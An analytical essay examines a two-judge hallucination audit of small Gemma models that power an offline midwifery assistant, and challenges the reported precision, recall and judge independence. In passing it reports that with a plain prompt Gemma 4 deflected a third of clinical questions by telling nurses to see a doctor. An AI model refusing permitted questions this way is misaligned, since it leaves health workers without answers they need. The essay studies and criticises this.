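A developer deciding which model to deploy can spend days checking answers, whereas a router has to choose its detector while the user waits. MAM-AI is a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. It runs offline on an Android device, where a small language model uses passages of clinical guidelines to answer questions. In June 2026, the researcher evaluating it used two judges to count unsupported content. Lynx-70B, a judge trained for this task, checked every answer, and GPT-5 then checked only the answers that Lynx had marked as failing.

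The audit was meant to help choose between two small Google models, Gemma 4 E4B and Gemma 3n E4B. Delay hardly mattered, but a wrong count could have made the less safe model look better. A judge of this size could not have run on the device. Even the assistant's own model, with 4 billion parameters, takes a median of 43 seconds to answer on a high-end tablet's processor.

### How the audit worked

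The questions come from a benchmark that the same researcher built and described in *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026). A language model wrote each question from a single guideline passage. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, then graded how useful various passages were for each question, on a scale from 0 to 6. For the audit, the assistant received the top three passages graded 5 or 6, so a failed search could not cause the errors. In live use, the search sometimes returns worse passages, which causes further errors.

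The two Gemma models and, for comparison, Qwen3.5-397B answered the same 2,989 questions. Each model used three prompts, for a total of nine versions and 26,901 answers. With the plain prompt, Gemma 4 had deflected a third of the questions in another test, often with advice to see a doctor. The deployed prompt tells the model to give first-line treatment before any referral, and the third prompt adds the structure of a consultation.

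Lynx returned "PASS" or "FAIL" for each answer, with its reasoning. GPT-5 then sorted the failed answers by their main fault. Suppose the passages say to inject 10 units of oxytocin after a birth. The categories would be:

- **Contradiction:** the answer says to inject 5 units.
- **Unsupported addition:** it recommends a second drug that the passages don't mention.
- **Omission:** it recommends oxytocin but leaves out the dose.
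- **Refusal:** it only tells the nurse to ask a doctor.
- **Unclear:** GPT-5 can't assign the answer to any of these.

Only contradictions and additions counted as unsupported content. Omissions and refusals may be unhelpful, but they don't state anything the source lacks.

Ren did not use gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored the answers' helpfulness elsewhere in the evaluation, for the audit. It labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations, and so failed validation criteria that Ren had fixed in advance. Its earlier validation was for a different task. Ren had chosen it to judge helpfulness partly by using a second benchmark, mamabench, which includes 6,853 physician judgements of whether a response meets a particular criterion. A judge can agree with physicians about such criteria and still be poor at deciding whether an answer stays within its source.

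### Why the first judge can afford false alarms

Lynx also flagged omissions and refusals, but GPT-5 could remove those flags. The researcher describes Lynx as having high recall and low precision, with a precision of 0.36 to 0.57 across the versions. That combination suits a first pass because GPT-5 checks each flag. A false alarm adds one GPT-5 call, but an error that Lynx misses doesn't get a second check.

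Suppose 150 of 3,000 answers are unsupported, a true rate of 5%. One detector catches 144 of them but flags 360 answers in total, a precision of 0.40. Another catches 105 and flags only 120, a precision of 0.88. If a second judge then checks every flagged answer and makes no mistakes, the measured rate is 4.8% with the noisy detector and 3.5% with the precise one. The noisy detector requires 240 more calls to the second judge, which would cost about $11 at the $46 per thousand that Bai and colleagues paid for GPT-5's detailed reports.

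*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) provides a real example. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 RAGTruth responses, and a second stage tried to repair only those. According to human labels, which covered every response, 943 were faulty. The detector found 740 of them, a recall of 78.5%, so the other 203 went unrepaired. An audit using the same detector followed by a perfect second judge would have reported that 27.4% of responses were faulty, instead of the true 34.9%.

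### What sorting the flags changed

The table gives GPT-5's counts for MAM-AI. The share that Lynx failed is the sum of the four categories divided by 2,989. It leaves out the unclear cases, which the researcher describes as few.

| Model and prompt | Contradictions | Additions | Omissions and refusals | Failed by Lynx | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, plain | 51 | 28 | 90 | 5.7% | 2.6% |
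| Gemma 4, deployed | 44 | 55 | 33 | 4.4% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4, consultation | 48 | 58 | 56 | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3n, plain | 91 | 96 | 61 | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 3n, deployed | 88 | 105 | 133 | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3n, consultation | 88 | 113 | 114 | 10.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen, plain | 16 | 59 | 10 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Qwen, deployed | 21 | 90 | 8 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen, consultation | 7 | 22 | 4 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

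These counts imply a precision of 0.47 to 0.93, depending on the version, which doesn't match the reported precision. For Qwen with the deployed prompt, precision could be as low as 0.57 only if GPT-5 had found about 76 flags unclear, in addition to the 119 it could sort. The reported range may come from a different sample.

Sorting reversed the conclusion about whether the deployed prompt made Gemma 4 more faithful to its sources. With that prompt, the final rate rose from 2.6% to 3.3%, although the failure rate based on Lynx's verdicts alone fell from 5.7% to 4.4%. The prompt reduced omissions and refusals, but additions nearly doubled. Some of those additions followed instructions, since the prompt lets the model name standard drugs and use general medical knowledge when the passages are not relevant.

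The categories also weaken the researcher's conclusion that Gemma 4 is about as faithful as Qwen. Their final rates are similar with the deployed prompt, but Gemma 4 contradicted its sources 44 times and Qwen 21 times. The gap was larger with the other two prompts. The combined rate does not show this difference, which matters to a nurse because a contradicted dose is usually more dangerous than a correct detail from outside the passages.

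The researcher traced 16 of the failed answers to guideline passages that contradicted each other. For example, one World Health Organization document defines the active phase of labour as starting at 4 cm of dilation and another at 5 cm, so an answer that follows either one contradicts the other. Both answers would pass under MiniCheck's rule, which requires only one supporting document.

### How many errors Lynx missed

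To estimate the misses, the researcher had GPT-5 judge 50 answers that Lynx had passed from each version, then extrapolated to all the passed answers. The results are hard to reconcile with high recall. If GPT-5's verdicts are right, Lynx's recall is the final rate divided by the extrapolated one:

| Model and prompt | Final rate | Extrapolated rate | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, plain | 2.6% | 19.1% | 14% |
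| Gemma 4, deployed | 3.3% | 23.1% | 14% |
| Gemma 4, consultation | 3.5% | 53.9% | 7% |
| Gemma 3n, plain | 6.3% | 27.1% | 23% |
| Gemma 3n, deployed | 6.5% | 45.7% | 14% |
| Gemma 3n, consultation | 6.7% | 47.2% | 14% |
| Qwen, plain | 2.5% | 48.2% | 5% |
| Qwen, deployed | 3.7% | 83.7% | 4% |
| Qwen, consultation | 1.0% | 96.0% | 1% |

The researcher considers the extrapolated rates unreliable and uses the final rates instead. According to the researcher, GPT-5 counted sound medical detail as unsupported whenever the three passages lacked it, so the extrapolated rate mostly measures answer length. Qwen wrote the longest answers and had the lowest final rate but the highest extrapolated rate.

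This may well explain why the rates are so high, but it doesn't make Lynx's recall any better. Under the audit's definition, a clinical claim that the passages don't support is an unsupported addition, even if it is true. Under Lynx's standard prompt, too, an answer "must not offer new information beyond the context". If Qwen's long answers contained a lot of such information, Lynx should have failed most of them. If GPT-5 was instead too strict with the passed answers, it may have been too strict with the failed ones too, and the final rates would be too high.

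Small samples can't explain the gap either. For Gemma 4 with the deployed prompt, the extrapolation implies that GPT-5 found faults in about 10 of the 50 passed answers, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. Even 11% would mean about 320 missed errors, compared with 99 found.

A sample of 50 was too small to confirm high recall. Even if GPT-5 had found no faults, the true share of faulty answers among those that Lynx passed could still have been almost 6%, which would mean about 166 missed errors and a recall of 37%. To show with 95% confidence that recall was at least 90%, GPT-5 would have had to check about 780 passed answers and find no faults.

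The original tests of Lynx don't settle the question. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B on 2,400 examples, half of them answers that GPT-4o had subtly altered to make them wrong. On HaluBench, their own set of about 15,000 examples, Lynx was 87.4% accurate and GPT-4o 86.5%, but they did not report recall or precision. On the RAGTruth part, which contains errors that models made unprompted, Lynx was 80.2% accurate and Llama without the added training was 83.8% accurate. Passing every answer would have scored 82.2%, because 160 of the 900 answers were faulty.

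Training on altered answers may be part of the reason. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), five detectors all had F1 scores above 0.8 on HaluEval's artificial errors, but below 0.7 on errors that models had made unprompted. MAM-AI also made its errors unprompted.

### Whether the choice of model still holds

If Lynx misses the same share of errors in both Gemma models, their final rates are too low but the ratio between them is right. Gemma 3n would still produce about twice as much unsupported content as Gemma 4. If Lynx misses a larger share of Gemma 4's errors, the comparison overstates Gemma 4's advantage.

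With the consultation prompt, Gemma 4 has a higher extrapolated rate than Gemma 3n (53.9% against 47.2%), so the researcher is wrong to say that the extrapolated rates are also higher for Gemma 3n with every prompt. With samples of 50, the differences with the consultation and plain prompts could easily be due to chance. The samples clearly favour Gemma 4 only with the deployed prompt.

A separate check for dangerous advice gives better support for choosing Gemma 4. The two Gemma models answered 312 Kenyan clinical cases with each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b flagged 31 answers as dangerous, 30 from Gemma 3n and one from Gemma 4. Claude Opus 4.8 reread those 31 and judged about 21 of Gemma 3n's to be dangerous, including one that gave about a tenth of the correct penicillin dose for syphilis. Gemma 4's flagged answer was correct first aid for a choking child. Claude did not reread the unflagged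 answers, so this check could also have missed dangerous ones, and no clinician has confirmed Claude's verdicts. But the check used different questions and judges, and its results also favoured Gemma 4.

### How independent the judges were

The researcher chose GPT-5 partly because it belongs to a different family from Lynx, the Gemma models and Qwen, which had graded the passages. Using another family is a sensible precaution against a judge favouring its own answers, but it doesn't justify the researcher's conclusion that the audit "shares no blind spot with what it audits".

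Lynx is built on Meta's Llama, but OpenAI's GPT-4o altered Lynx's training answers and wrote the reasoning that Ravi and colleagues trained Lynx to reproduce. GPT-5 is also from OpenAI, so its criteria for a fault may overlap with GPT-4o's. Qwen3.5-397B graded the passages and was also one of the three models under audit. If it gives higher grades to passages that contain what it would have answered without them, its own answers will look more faithful.

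Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, with no publicly known link between them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same 6 of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both usually chose it consistently. The sample of 46 questions is small. Both studies also tested question answering, while a judge given the source has less need to rely on beliefs that other models may share.

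### What the first pass saved

For Gemma 4 with the deployed prompt, Lynx flagged 132 of 2,989 answers, not counting unclear cases, so GPT-5 had to recheck 4.4% of them. Even at the lowest reported precision, 0.36, the 99 confirmed errors would imply 275 flags, or 9.2% of the answers. The first pass therefore avoided between 91% and 96% of the GPT-5 calls.

Across all nine versions, GPT-5 sorted about 1,590 answers and judged 450 more in the samples. Having GPT-5 read every answer would have taken 26,901 calls, so the audit avoided about 24,900. At $46 per thousand calls, that saved about $1,140, minus the cost of running Lynx. Ravi and colleagues ran their 70-billion-parameter models on eight H100 graphics cards. If each card costs $2 an hour, $1,140 would pay for about 71 hours on all eight, or 9.5 seconds per answer. Lynx can process many answers at once, so it would probably need far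 less time.

The saving is small for a decision about medical advice. GPT-5 could have read every answer that the two Gemma models gave with the deployed prompt for about $275. That would have removed the uncertainty about Lynx's misses, but it would not have shown whether GPT-5 was too strict. To settle that, clinicians would have to label some of the answers that Lynx passed. Labeling 200 answers from each model would take them 20 hours at three minutes per answer.
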